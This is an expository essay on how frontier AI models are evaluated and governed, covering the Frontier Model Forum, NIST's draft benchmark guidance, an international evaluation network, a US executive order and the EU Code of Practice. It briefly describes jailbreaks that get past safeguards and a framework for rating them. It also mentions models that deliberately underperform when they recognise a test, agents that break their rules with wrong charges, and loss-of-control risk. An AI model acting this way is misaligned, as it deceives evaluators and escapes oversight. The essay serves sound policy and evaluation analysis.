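The best argument for the Forum is that its members have experience nobody else has. Each has watched several generations of its own models develop, before release and with the safeguards off. Rivals would not normally discuss this with each other, but in March 2025 the members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum also works quickly. It published four technical reports between April and August 2025, while European committees were falling behind on standards for the AI Act. It also put the six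 biological thresholds side by side, so outsiders can see that they differ.

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), whose authors include people from the Standards Council of Canada, MLCommons and MIT, compares AI companies' safety frameworks with international risk management standards. It credits the companies' frameworks with concrete mechanisms such as capability thresholds and predefined triggers for evaluations.

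The claim that nobody else can pool this experience needs some qualification, because METR and the AI Security Institute have tested models from more than one developer and neither is an association of developers. They see less of each company's internal work, but they can compare companies without needing them to agree on what to say.

The main weakness of the Forum's documents is that the members have to agree on them. The documents mostly describe what members already do, so a practice is presented as a consensus if all six follow it and as something developers "may choose" if only two do. They are unlikely to include a demanding rule unless the members have already accepted it. Nobody involved in the decision represents the people who would be harmed if a threshold were too high. The Forum says that deciding how much risk is acceptable requires public discussion and diverse voices, but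 its procedure doesn't give those voices a vote.

Written agreement does not guarantee similar conduct either. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that grades AI companies on safety, found in *Wrapping up 2025* that many companies partly followed emerging standards but that the depth and quality of their work remained uneven. This is a criticism of the companies, not the Forum, but the Forum has no stated way to make a member improve.

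The Frontier Model Forum's borrowing from others is easier to trace than its influence on public rules. The Forum acknowledges that its report on capability assessments draws on work by the AI Security Institute, NIST, METR, the RAND Corporation and a California policy group, as well as on the paper by Shevlane and colleagues. The Forum's own work also has a route into law. It describes its biosafety threshold as an "emerging industry consensus", so a member could plausibly cite the threshold under California's rule on "industry-consensus best practices".

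### New work in 2026

The Forum has given much of its attention in 2026 to cyberattacks. By February, every member had a framework that named advanced cyber threats as a key risk, according to the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). Later briefs cover incident reporting (May), security for AI agents (June), multilingual tests for weapons and cyber risks (July), and agents that use biological software (July). A February brief covers "adversarial distillation", which means training a model on a rival's outputs against the rival's wishes. Preventing this serves the members' interests in both safety and protecting their products.

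The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presents version 1.0 of a scale for rating jailbreaks, which are repeatable tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic had already published an early draft of a severity scale that it was developing with partners. Under the Forum's framework, assessors score a jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how wide a range of capabilities it covers, how easy it is to use and how easily others could discover it. The combined rating should help companies fix the most dangerous jailbreaks first. Executives from five of the six companies praised the framework in the announcement, which quotes no one from Meta.

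A common scale would solve a problem, since two companies may now rate the same jailbreak quite differently. But a company has a reason to score flaws in its own product low, so it matters whether independent assessors would give the same rating. The Forum says it will test whether different assessors agree. It is accepting public comments until 21 December 2026 and will review them in consultation with its members.

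## Evaluation guidance written by government institutes

Like the Frontier Model Forum, government institutes publish guidance on testing and ask for comments. But at the institutes, officials write the text and decide what to change, and companies can only comment. Companies still have some influence, because officials gained much of their experience by testing the companies' models and need the companies' permission to test the next ones.

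In the United States, most of this guidance comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. NIST does not regulate AI companies, so following its guidance is voluntary. Its AI unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), writes guidance and tests models before release.

### A draft on automated benchmarks

On 30 January 2026 CAISI published NIST AI 800-2, draft guidance on evaluating language models, and the agents built on them, with benchmarks that software can run and score. In its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST says the practices reflect CAISI's experience of evaluating frontier models with leading American AI organisations, as well as research at NIST and elsewhere. Companies had therefore contributed to the guidance before anyone commented on the draft.

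The draft follows the order of an evaluator's work, starting with defining the objective and then selecting a benchmark that suits it. For a serious risk, the objective may be to find the model's best or worst behaviour instead of its average.

The next step is the protocol, which includes the prompts, settings, number of attempts and scoring. NIST gives four aims for it: comparable results, conditions close to real use, controlled costs and, where the objective calls for it, the model's best performance. These aims can conflict. DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026), a French-language summary of the draft, gives the example of limiting an agent to 500,000 tokens, weighted across input and output. This limit makes comparing two agents fairer and cheaper, but it may hide what a patient attacker could achieve with more tokens.

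The evaluator then writes the code, runs the test, tracks the results and looks for bugs. To help detect contamination, NIST recommends canary strings, which are unique sequences of characters placed in the test files. A model that can reproduce one has probably seen the questions in training.

In the last stage, analysis and reporting, evaluators should state the uncertainty, consider publishing results for each question as well as the average, and limit their claims to what the test supports. NIST also lists releasing transcripts as an "emerging" practice. If the invented developer had followed this guidance, it would have published the settings behind its score of 57 per cent and claimed only that its model could give good written advice on problems like those in the test.

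NIST asked commenters which practices were established and which were only emerging. The companies run many of these tests, so they are well placed to answer, but the answer also affects them. Under California's rule on "industry-consensus best practices", a developer that kept its transcripts private could plausibly point out that NIST regards releasing them as an emerging practice.

The comment period closed on 31 March. CAISI accepted comments in any form, including marked-up copies of the draft. It did not plan to publish them, but warned that emails might be subject to public disclosure. A company could therefore send a rewritten paragraph, and the public might see only the final wording. In July, guidance from an international group that includes CAISI still cited the January draft, and NIST does not appear to have issued a final version since.

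### What commenters asked for

Some commenters published their letters, including EPIC, an American privacy group (*Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations*), and The Box Commons (*Comment on NIST AI 800-2*, 2026). The Box Commons wanted NIST to treat safe behaviour as a separate subject of evaluation. It also wanted the guidance to cover tests used for certification, since insurers and regulators increasingly rely on results they may lack the expertise to interpret.

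The most detailed of these letters is *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University. They praised the draft's structure but argued that it focuses on whether a model can do a task and neglects whether it does so reliably.

Suppose two agents each complete an average of 70 per cent of 100 tasks. One always fails the same 30 tasks, while the other has a 70 per cent chance of completing any task on each attempt. Over five runs, the first agent completes the same 70 tasks every time, but the second would be expected to complete only about 17 tasks in all five runs, because $0.7^5 \approx 0.17$. A business could avoid the first agent's failures by not giving it those 30 tasks, but this wouldn't work for the second agent, which could fail any task.

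The Princeton group tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs. They measured consistency, robustness to changes such as a reworded request, the agents' ability to predict their own failures, and the severity of those failures. Accuracy rose steadily in models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The researchers call these findings preliminary and acknowledge that they used a limited set of benchmarks.

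They asked NIST to make reliability a fifth aim of the protocol and to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement, whereas the draft presents the number of attempts mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They also wanted NIST to describe transcripts as essential for judging an agent's safety. In a customer-service test, for example, transcripts showed that agents most often broke their rules by making wrong charges and refunds, which final scores alone would not have revealed.

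The case for repeated runs is strong when a company wants to know whether it can leave an agent unsupervised. The case is less clear for tests of dangerous capability, because an attacker who can easily try again may need only one success. Five runs also cost roughly five times as much as one. NIST could reasonably require repeated runs for claims about dependable performance and make them optional for a first check.

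### The Frontier Model Forum's request for an appendix

NIST also runs a project called Zero Drafts, which prepares early texts that formal standards committees can take up. One draft is for a standard on testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) for all kinds of AI. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) commented on the draft's outline on 12 September 2025.

The Forum argued that general-purpose AI needs separate treatment. A program that looks for pneumonia in X-rays has a narrow range of inputs and outputs, so its testers know in advance what could go wrong, whereas nobody can list everything a large language model might be able to do. The Forum therefore asked for an appendix on advanced general-purpose AI and recommended that NIST draw on "these and similar emerging practices", meaning the Forum's own four technical reports. It hoped the result would go to the joint ISO/IEC committee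 on AI.

If NIST agreed, practices that the member companies had described to the Forum's staff could enter an international standard through an American government draft. Some of the Forum's advice would improve the standard, such as its requests that NIST distinguish a model from the finished product built around it, involve people with laboratory experience in biological tests, and state whether the text also applies to conformity assessment.

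The Forum's request on marginal risk deserves more scrutiny. The Forum wanted evaluators, in many cases, to compare a model with applications and resources already available. That baseline permits what the Forum itself had called "risk creep", and not all its members had agreed to use it. A standard that adopted the Forum's wording could favour the more permissive baseline without anyone openly arguing for it.

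The letter is evidence of what the companies' association wanted, but not of what NIST accepted. Because the letter is public, anyone can compare it with later versions of the standard, which nobody can do with unpublished comments on AI 800-2.

### One average, two margins of error

In February 2026 NIST published a companion report on the statistics of benchmarks, AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). The report analysed 22 language models on three existing benchmarks. This required only the access that paying customers have, so the work did not depend on special help from developers.

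NIST's accompanying summary, *New Report*, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (how well a model does on the exact questions in a test) from generalized accuracy (how well it would do on the wider set of similar questions). The average score can be the same for both, but the uncertainty differs.

Take a test of 100 questions that a model tries ten times each. It answers half of them correctly 90 per cent of the time and the other half 30 per cent of the time, so its average is 60 per cent. If we care only about these 100 questions, the uncertainty comes from the luck of each attempt. With $n$ questions, $k$ tries and a success rate of $p_i$ on question $i$, the standard error is

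$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_i \frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{k}} = \frac{1}{100}\sqrt{\frac{50(0.9)(0.1)+50(0.3)(0.7)}{10}} \approx 0.012,$$

or about 1.2 percentage points. The 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 58 to 62.

If the questions stand for a wider set, the choice of questions matters too, because another 100 might have included more of the hard ones. The success rates lie 30 points above or below the average, which gives a variance of $0.3^2 = 0.09$ between questions. Luck in the ten attempts adds 0.015. The standard error is then

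$$\sqrt{\frac{0.09+0.015}{100}} \approx 0.032,$$

or about 3.2 points, and the interval widens to roughly 54 to 66.

| Tries per question | Standard error for these 100 questions | Standard error for the wider set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 points | 4.9 points |
| 10 | 1.2 points | 3.2 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 3.0 points |

After ten tries per question, further tries hardly reduce the error for the wider set of questions. Halving that 3.2-point error would take about 400 questions instead of 100.

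For a test of dangerous capability, the wider interval is usually the relevant one, since an attacker will not ask exactly the questions in the test. If a developer had set its threshold at 56 per cent, the narrow interval would put this model clearly above it, but the wider one would leave the result uncertain. The developer should therefore say in advance which accuracy its threshold refers to.

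Even the wider interval is valid only if the questions are a fair sample of the problems that matter. If the biologists who wrote them avoided everything that was hard to mark, the formula would not correct for that.

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada applies the same idea to two models that score 83 and 87 on a 100-question test. Their intervals overlap, so the higher-scoring model may not be better. Overlap is only a rough check, because when both models answer the same questions, comparing their results question by question can reveal a difference that is not apparent from the separate intervals.

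Keller and colleagues also show how to get more information from the same results with a generalized linear mixed model. In a simple version, the log-odds of a correct answer equal the model's ability minus the question's difficulty:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \text{ability} - \text{difficulty}.$$

Software estimates both quantities from the results of many models on many questions. This often gives narrower intervals for generalized accuracy, but it requires more assumptions. A common one is that question difficulties follow a bell curve, which the example above would violate because its questions fall into an easy group and a hard group. Evaluators can check for such problems by looking at the estimated difficulties.

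The method can also expose flaws in a benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the writers' difficulty rating for each question had little relation to how hard it was for the models. On two tasks from another benchmark, a group of models averaged about 83 per cent. On the task about tables, they were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On the task about logical arguments, they were more likely to give different answers when asked the same question again.

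### What ten governments agreed on

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first best-practice document, *Best Practice*, in July 2026. The Network's members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes and later dropped "safety" from its name.

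CAISI hosted the members, companies and other technical organisations for discussions in San Diego in December 2025, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). Industry leaders and civil society groups also attended the July meeting in Seoul, where the members presented their guidance.

Agreement seems to have been hard to reach at the San Diego meeting. The British AI Security Institute considers risk modelling essential, but its account of the meeting, *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, lists the use of risk models in evaluations as an open question, because some tests only measure general performance. The participants also disagreed about how flexible reporting templates should be. They agreed on broader principles, such as having a clear objective, checking the quality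 of results and considering different languages.

The July guidance builds on AI 800-2 but is for outside evaluators who use existing tests. It is most specific about elicitation. It recommends that evaluators split the questions into three separate groups, with perhaps two to five questions for exploring the model's behaviour, 70 to 80 per cent for tuning the prompts and settings, and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent for the final score. This would have stopped the invented developer from tuning its prompt on the questions it later counted towards the score.

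It would also have made the result much less certain. With 3 questions for exploration and 75 for tuning, the developer would have had 22 left. A score near 57 per cent on 22 questions has a standard error of about 11 points and a 95 per cent interval of roughly 36 to 78. The Network notes that the percentages are only a starting point and that the absolute size of each group matters more. A small test may not have enough questions for both tuning and a useful final score.

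Much of the other advice is about errors that an average score can hide. Evaluators should start with small runs, keep full records, read the transcripts of failed attempts and check a sample of automatic grades against human ones. They should look for cheating and for signs that the model may have recognised the test. They should also compare early results with the developer's reported scores or other published evaluations, and investigate large differences. This can reveal a faulty setup, such as a provider serving a weaker version of the model. But if nobody else has tested the model, the developer's score is the only reference, and an evaluator may look harder for errors in a result that contradicts it than in one that agrees.

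The guidance mostly covers automatically marked sets of existing questions. It does not cover tests of agents, safeguards or propensity, uplift studies, or assessments that require specialist expertise. It also does not explain how to build a new test or interpret results, so an evaluator who follows it could establish that a model scores 57 per cent, but not whether that score is dangerous.

The Network chose automated question sets because new outside evaluators will probably start with automated tests. This choice doesn't show that other methods are unready for standardisation, though question sets are the easiest to standardise, since two evaluators can run the same questions with the same settings and compare results. The results of an uplift study depend on who takes part and how hard they try, and attackers change their methods in response to new safeguards. The Network also refers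 new evaluators to existing guidance on agents, including the Princeton group's research on reliability, and to the RAND Corporation's advice on uplift studies.

Institutes are already working towards common guidance on some of the omitted methods. In *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the AI Security Institute says the Network will give particular attention to agents next. On 24 November NIST published a draft about uplift, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and invited comments until 22 February 2027. "SI" stands for "super intelligence". In September 2026 the White House ordered federal agencies to use that term for AI, as TechRadar reported in *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.

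Governments can therefore agree on how to use an evaluation method well before they agree on what its results mean. A standard procedure for uplift studies would make them easier to compare, but it would not determine whether a 5-point increase in an attacker's chance of success is acceptable. Organisers would also still need money and participants for each study.

### CAISI as industry's contact and as tester

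CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and gave it a more business-friendly mandate, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. CAISI was to help companies develop voluntary standards, make voluntary agreements with AI developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security. By October 2026 its name had changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

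CAISI is therefore industry's main contact in the government and also examines industry's products. In May 2026 it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). The agreements let officials test models before and after release, including in classified settings. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with weaker safeguards or none.

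CAISI learns from its tests what good guidance should contain, and companies may share more with an agency that cannot fine them. CAISI's staff also do not depend on fees from the companies whose models they test. But the agreements are voluntary, so an official who publishes a damaging result may later have to ask the same company for access to its next model.

CAISI's publication record is consistent with that concern but does not prove it. NIST's list of CAISI announcements up to mid-2026 includes far fewer than 40 evaluations, and two of those are of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. CAISI could download DeepSeek V4 Pro and test it without the company's permission, so publishing an unfavourable result did not put its access at risk. National policy may also explain why CAISI published these evaluations, since its mandate includes assessing foreign AI systems. Some results on unreleased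 American models may also be too sensitive to publish.

CAISI's guidance is formally voluntary, but developers that want to sell AI to the government may come to have a commercial reason to follow it. In March 2026 CAISI agreed to help the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for federal agencies, evaluate models on a shared government platform. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reported that the two bodies plan to produce guidelines and checklists for other agencies. The General Services Administration did not answer when FedScoop asked whether it would make its assessments public.

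### Questions that developers cannot see

A developer can train a model on a public test even when the evaluation procedure is good. On 27 July 2026 NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation programme (AITE) to test models on data hidden from their developers. A different part of NIST, its Technology Test and Evaluation Division, runs the programme, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*.

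Researchers and other experts can contribute data and a task, and NIST then tells them how leading models perform on it. Developers can submit models and learn how they compare with others under the same scoring. This separates the people who write the tasks from the companies whose models are tested on them. Submission is voluntary, so a developer with a poor model can choose not to submit it.

The first tests cover quantum science, genomics and public-safety video, using models that handle both images and text. These subjects are not closely related to weapons or cyberattacks, so AITE currently does more for fair comparison than for safety. NIST begins with only a few outside models and tasks and plans to expand in four phases. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST warns against treating early results as a prediction of general performance.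 NIST also says that publishing a result does not mean it endorses the product.

Whether the questions stay secret also depends on where the model runs. If it runs on the developer's computers, NIST has to send each question there and rely on the developer not to keep it. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada recommends withholding a large proportion of a test's questions, because developers can use published ones to generate similar questions for training. The department considers impartial outside bodies well suited to keeping the withheld questions.

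CAISI has also worked with a private company, Scale AI, to build a held-out test. In October 2026 Scale released DualChem, the first benchmark from a partnership announced in February 2025. Its 600 chemistry questions could each serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and reviewers with doctoral-level expertise checked them. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 models, which answered about half the questions correctly on average, and that the best scored roughly 67 per cent. The models usually answered even the questions they identified as possibly dangerous.

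Scale says it kept the data away from the models so that developers could not fit their models to it. But Scale supplies data to AI developers, so its commercial relationships matter even though it is not testing its own frontier model. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada advises evaluators to disclose such ties. CAISI's involvement gives some reassurance, but readers could judge the test better if they knew who had the final say over its questions and scoring.

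### Executive Order 14409 and a classified test

In the United States, Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, assigns a small group of national security officials to build a classified process for benchmarking the most serious cyber capabilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains how it works. The director of the National Security Agency, the American electronic intelligence service, sets the standards and decides whether a model meets the secret threshold for a "covered frontier model". The government then asks participating developers for access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

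The order keeps the voluntary approach but has an intelligence agency set one dangerous-capability threshold for all participating companies, using knowledge of foreign attackers that the companies lack. In the frameworks that the Forum compared, each company wrote its own threshold. Secrecy also makes it harder for developers to train their models specifically to pass the test.

The drawback is that few people can check the agency's work. The Federation of American Scientists objects that one official both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It also notes that the order gives no public criteria for choosing trusted partners, who receive valuable early access to new models.

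The Federation proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres already have secure facilities and relevant experience. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Government officials would still make the final decision. The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. It accepts that another layer of review would take time and resources, which could be a serious drawback if the government has only 30 days.

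Even a brief outside review of the benchmark could be valuable, and it could happen before any model arrives. If a classified test has faults like those in SWE-bench Pro, only people with clearance can find them, and under the order those people are mainly the officials who built the test.

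## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

NIST's guidance is voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models in the EU to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms arising from these models' abilities. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than $10^{25}$ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. It gives little detail on how to test these models.

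The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary and has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter is meant only for the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign and follow the Code can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than other methods offer. This protection is weaker than the presumption of compliance that a formal European standard can give. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) warn in the safety chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, that following the Code is not conclusive evidence that a company has met its obligations.

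### Who drafted the Code

The Commission appointed outside experts to write the Code in the autumn of 2024. Nine of them led the safety chapter. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, they describe themselves as independent, with experience in industry, academia and policymaking. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk. Anka Reuel, who later led the work on evaluation cards, was a vice-chair of the governance group.

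About 1,000 participants, including companies, academics, civil society groups and national officials, could comment on the drafts. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes four working groups. The first covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered risk assessment, technical measures and governance for the most advanced models.

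Model providers also had their own meetings. In March 2025 the European Commission promised dedicated workshops for them and for representatives of national governments in *Third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*. The following month Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that investigates corporate lobbying, argued that model providers had been given privileged access to the drafting.

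According to the Commission's announcement, every participant could join the working group discussions, and the chairs planned additional workshops for civil society and for downstream companies, which build products on other companies' models. This answers part of that charge, but the announcement also confirms that model providers had a separate channel.

There was a reasonable case for giving the companies a separate meeting. They would have to carry out the tests, and they might not explain their security arrangements in front of several hundred outsiders. But a company could also use the meeting to argue that a duty was too expensive, and critics who were not there could not rebut the argument. The main safeguard was that the chairs, who did not represent the companies, wrote the text.

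### How the clause on outside testing changed

The first draft, from November 2024, asked signatories to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" of their most advanced models. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* reported that the draft suggested testers could include outside evaluators and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

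By the Code's third draft, interface's *Position Statement* described mandatory outside assessment before release as arguably the most contentious measure of the process. The think tank supported the measure and reported growing opposition from industry representatives.

The final text kept the duty but weakened it in some ways and strengthened it in others. A developer must have qualified outsiders evaluate its model unless the model is about as safe as an earlier one, or the developer has searched for suitable evaluators and failed to appoint any. The clause no longer names the AI Office as a possible tester. But it specifies the qualifications evaluators need and entitles them to adequate access, information and time, which the phrase "sufficient independent expert testing" left open.

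The code still requires outside testing, but with exceptions. Comparing the drafts cannot show whose argument persuaded the chairs. The exceptions suit developers, but they also solve real problems, since few organisations can test for biological or cyber risks and testing a minor model may not be worth their time.

The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) also dropped key performance indicators, which the AI Office might have used to track companies' compliance, and made the reporting commitments more precise. The final Code has ten commitments for the most advanced models, down from 16 in that draft. The number of commitments is a poor guide to the burden on companies, because most contain several measures. The Code was due on 2 May 2025, according to *Europe's New AI Rulebook* (Jackson, 2025), and came out ten weeks late.

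### What the AI Office, other firms and the public receive

The transparency chapter comes with a Model Documentation Form, which the chairs introduced in the third draft. It applies to general-purpose models of every size, except open-source models without systemic risk. The form collects information for two groups of readers.

Downstream firms receive the information they need to use the model, such as its intended uses, licence, accepted inputs and outputs, and instructions for building it into a product. The authorities can ask for more, including how the developer trained the model and how much computing power and energy the training took. According to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, the developer provides this additional information only when the AI Office or a national authority requests it and gives the legal basis for the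 request.

The public has no right to the completed form, although the Code encourages developers to consider publishing some of it. The Act separately requires them to publish a summary of the content they used for training.

For the most advanced models, the safety chapter requires a much fuller document, the Safety and Security Model Report. Unlike a system card, this report is written for the AI Office, and the developer must send it by the time the model goes on sale. If the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send the report up to 15 business days late, provided it first sends an interim report with its reasons for releasing the model.

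The full report contains every test result relevant to the systemic risks. It must explain how the developer elicited the model's abilities, how it marked the answers and how the scores compare with human baselines. It also includes at least five examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, chosen at random so that the developer can't pick only harmless ones. The developer may redact the full report only if national security law requires it.

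The hypothetical developer therefore could not satisfy the AI Office with a single sentence reporting a score of 57 per cent, although the public might still see little more than that. A signatory has to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it can remove sensitive commercial information. If its model counts as about as safe as an earlier one, it need not publish one.

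The Code takes almost the reverse approach to STREAM, which asks developers to explain their tests to any outside expert who wants to check them. Under the Code, developers give the AI Office more information than STREAM requires, but outside experts, such as university biologists, have to trust the Office to notice a bad test.

### Four risks that every developer must assess

The companies in the Frontier Model Forum choose which risks their safety frameworks cover. Samwald and colleagues give signatories less choice. For each of their most advanced models, they must assess four "specified" systemic risks:

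- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.** The model makes an attack or accident with such materials easier or more damaging.
- **Loss of control.** People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence.** The model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale, for instance by finding software flaws automatically.
- **Harmful manipulation.** The model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers, through deception or personalised persuasion.

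The first three overlap heavily with the domains on which the Forum's members agree, but the fourth, manipulation, is not among those domains. A signatory must assess its model for manipulation risk before concluding that the risk is low, and can't leave the subject out as too speculative.

Developers must also look for other systemic risks, starting from five broad types, including risks to public health and fundamental rights. Samwald and colleagues' examples include discrimination, privacy and public mental health. This brings back into consideration some harms that the Forum's criteria tend to exclude, such as a model that works badly for one group of people. But the developer decides whether such a harm is serious and widespread enough to count as systemic.

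The developer also sets its own thresholds, which the Code calls "systemic risk tiers". For the four specified risks, these must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and at least one tier must lie above the model's present level. The developer must also leave a safety margin for weak elicitation and later improvements in the model. The Code does not set a number for how much help with a biological weapon is too much.

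### What a proper evaluation involves

The third appendix to the safety chapter sets the rules for testing. It requires evaluations to have internal validity (the results are accurate for the test itself), external validity (they are a fair guide to the model's behaviour outside the test) and reproducibility (other researchers can obtain them again). Samwald and colleagues list ways to demonstrate these qualities, including using large samples, repeating runs, reading the transcripts and keeping test data out of training.

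Elicitation must be at least "state-of-the-art". The developer has to match the skill of people who might misuse the model and give it the tools that the finished product is likely to have. The developer must also reduce the chance that the model deliberately does badly because it has recognised the test. The invented developer therefore could not report only its 41 per cent, since both an attacker and an ordinary customer could connect the model to a search engine.

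If the decision to release a model depends on its safeguards, the developer must also test how those safeguards hold up under attack. The hypothetical developer would have to try to break its last-minute biology filter, and consider how well it works now and how likely it is to fail later.

The people who run the tests need relevant qualifications, such as a doctorate, three years' work in the field or a widely used evaluation method that they developed. They also need enough computing power, engineering help and time. Samwald and colleagues suggest allowing at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. The hypothetical developer had three weeks, or 15 business days, until launch, so under the Code it would probably have had to start testing earlier or release later.

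Outside evaluators must have expertise in the risk, adequate information security and a willingness to protect commercial secrets. To count as independent, they must not depend on the developer financially, operationally or managerially, and must reach their conclusions free from its control. The developer may not store or analyse their inputs or the model's outputs without their permission.

### When a developer can skip outside evaluation

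The first exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must have no materially different route to harm, and it must score no higher than the reference on up-to-date benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The developer must also know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. This resembles the "relative assessment" that the Frontier Model Forum recommends for minor models.

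A model can qualify as the reference either by completing the Code's full risk assessment, with the results sent to the AI Office, or by having been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025. A developer could thus compare a new model with an old one that nobody had assessed under these rules, provided the developer had no other reason to think the old one unacceptably risky. The practical effect is limited because leading models have improved so much since then that a new flagship is unlikely to score as low as a model from early 2025. The exception is more useful for small and cheap models.

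Noisy tests are a more lasting problem. Suppose the reference model scored 50 on the 100 laboratory questions and the new model scores 57. Each score has a standard error of about 5 points, so the difference has a standard error of about $\sqrt{5^2+5^2} \approx 7$, if the two results are independent. The 95 per cent interval for the difference is roughly −7 to +21. A developer could misuse the exception by claiming it because the test found no clear increase. Samwald and colleagues require a wide safety margin for measurement error, so a test too small to detect an increase should count against the exception.

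The developer can also skip outside evaluation if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint any. It must then treat the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

A company might write a call for evaluators that few could answer, or offer terms that they would refuse. The Code guards against this by requiring the company to justify each use of an exception in its report to the AI Office, where an official can challenge the company's initial judgement.

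### What "appropriate" access could mean

Outside evaluators' work is limited by their access to models, and the Code's provisions on access rely heavily on the words "adequate" and "appropriate". Samwald and colleagues define "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether through best practice, the state of the art or a more innovative approach. They define "best practice" as what the providers of the most advanced models accept as the best way to assess and reduce risk. The regulated companies' views therefore help define what the law may expect of them.

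Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, try to make these words concrete. They come from research organisations and universities, not AI companies. They distinguish access to the model, information about it and time to test it, and combine these into three levels, each including everything in the level below.

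| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model** | Ask questions, read the reasoning, use versions without refusal training, switch filters off | Fine-tune on the evaluator's own data, change how the model selects words, see the probability of each word | Inspect and change the model's internal workings, examine the filters directly |
| **Information** | Sensitive topics in the training data, system prompt, brief statements about internal tests, how the safeguards work | Detailed methods of internal tests, settings used in the product | Breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts |
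| **Time** | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| **Matching term in the Code** | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |

The first level is called "black-box" access because the evaluator sees the inputs and outputs but not what happens between them. The second is called "grey-box" and the third "white-box".

Deeper access helps because questions alone are an inefficient way to find rare behaviour. If a model gives a dangerous answer on 1 per cent of attempts, an evaluator who asks 100 times has a 37 per cent chance of never seeing it, since $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. If the answer is short and the evaluator can see the probabilities the model assigns to each word, a single attempt may be enough to estimate the risk. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that refusal training has hidden, and white-box methods can reveal some abilities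 that no question would bring out.

Information helps in a different way, because an evaluator who knows the developer's own results can find gaps in them. At present, evaluators may receive very little information. Charnock and colleagues mention that OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. METR could report that assurance but could not check it without seeing the results.

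Companies have reasons to be cautious about giving evaluators deeper access. Word probabilities can help reveal the size and structure of a secret model, and a stolen description of a filter would help an attacker get past it. Staff have to supervise the evaluators, and a long test can delay a launch. Charnock and colleagues answer that other industries handle similar risks with temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and confidentiality agreements, and that a company can offer deeper access through a controlled connection while keeping the model on its own computers. They consider the second level "clearly within reach". The argument is plausible for that level, parts of which companies have already granted. It is less certain for white-box access to closed models. The paper found no company that had tried this with outside evaluators.

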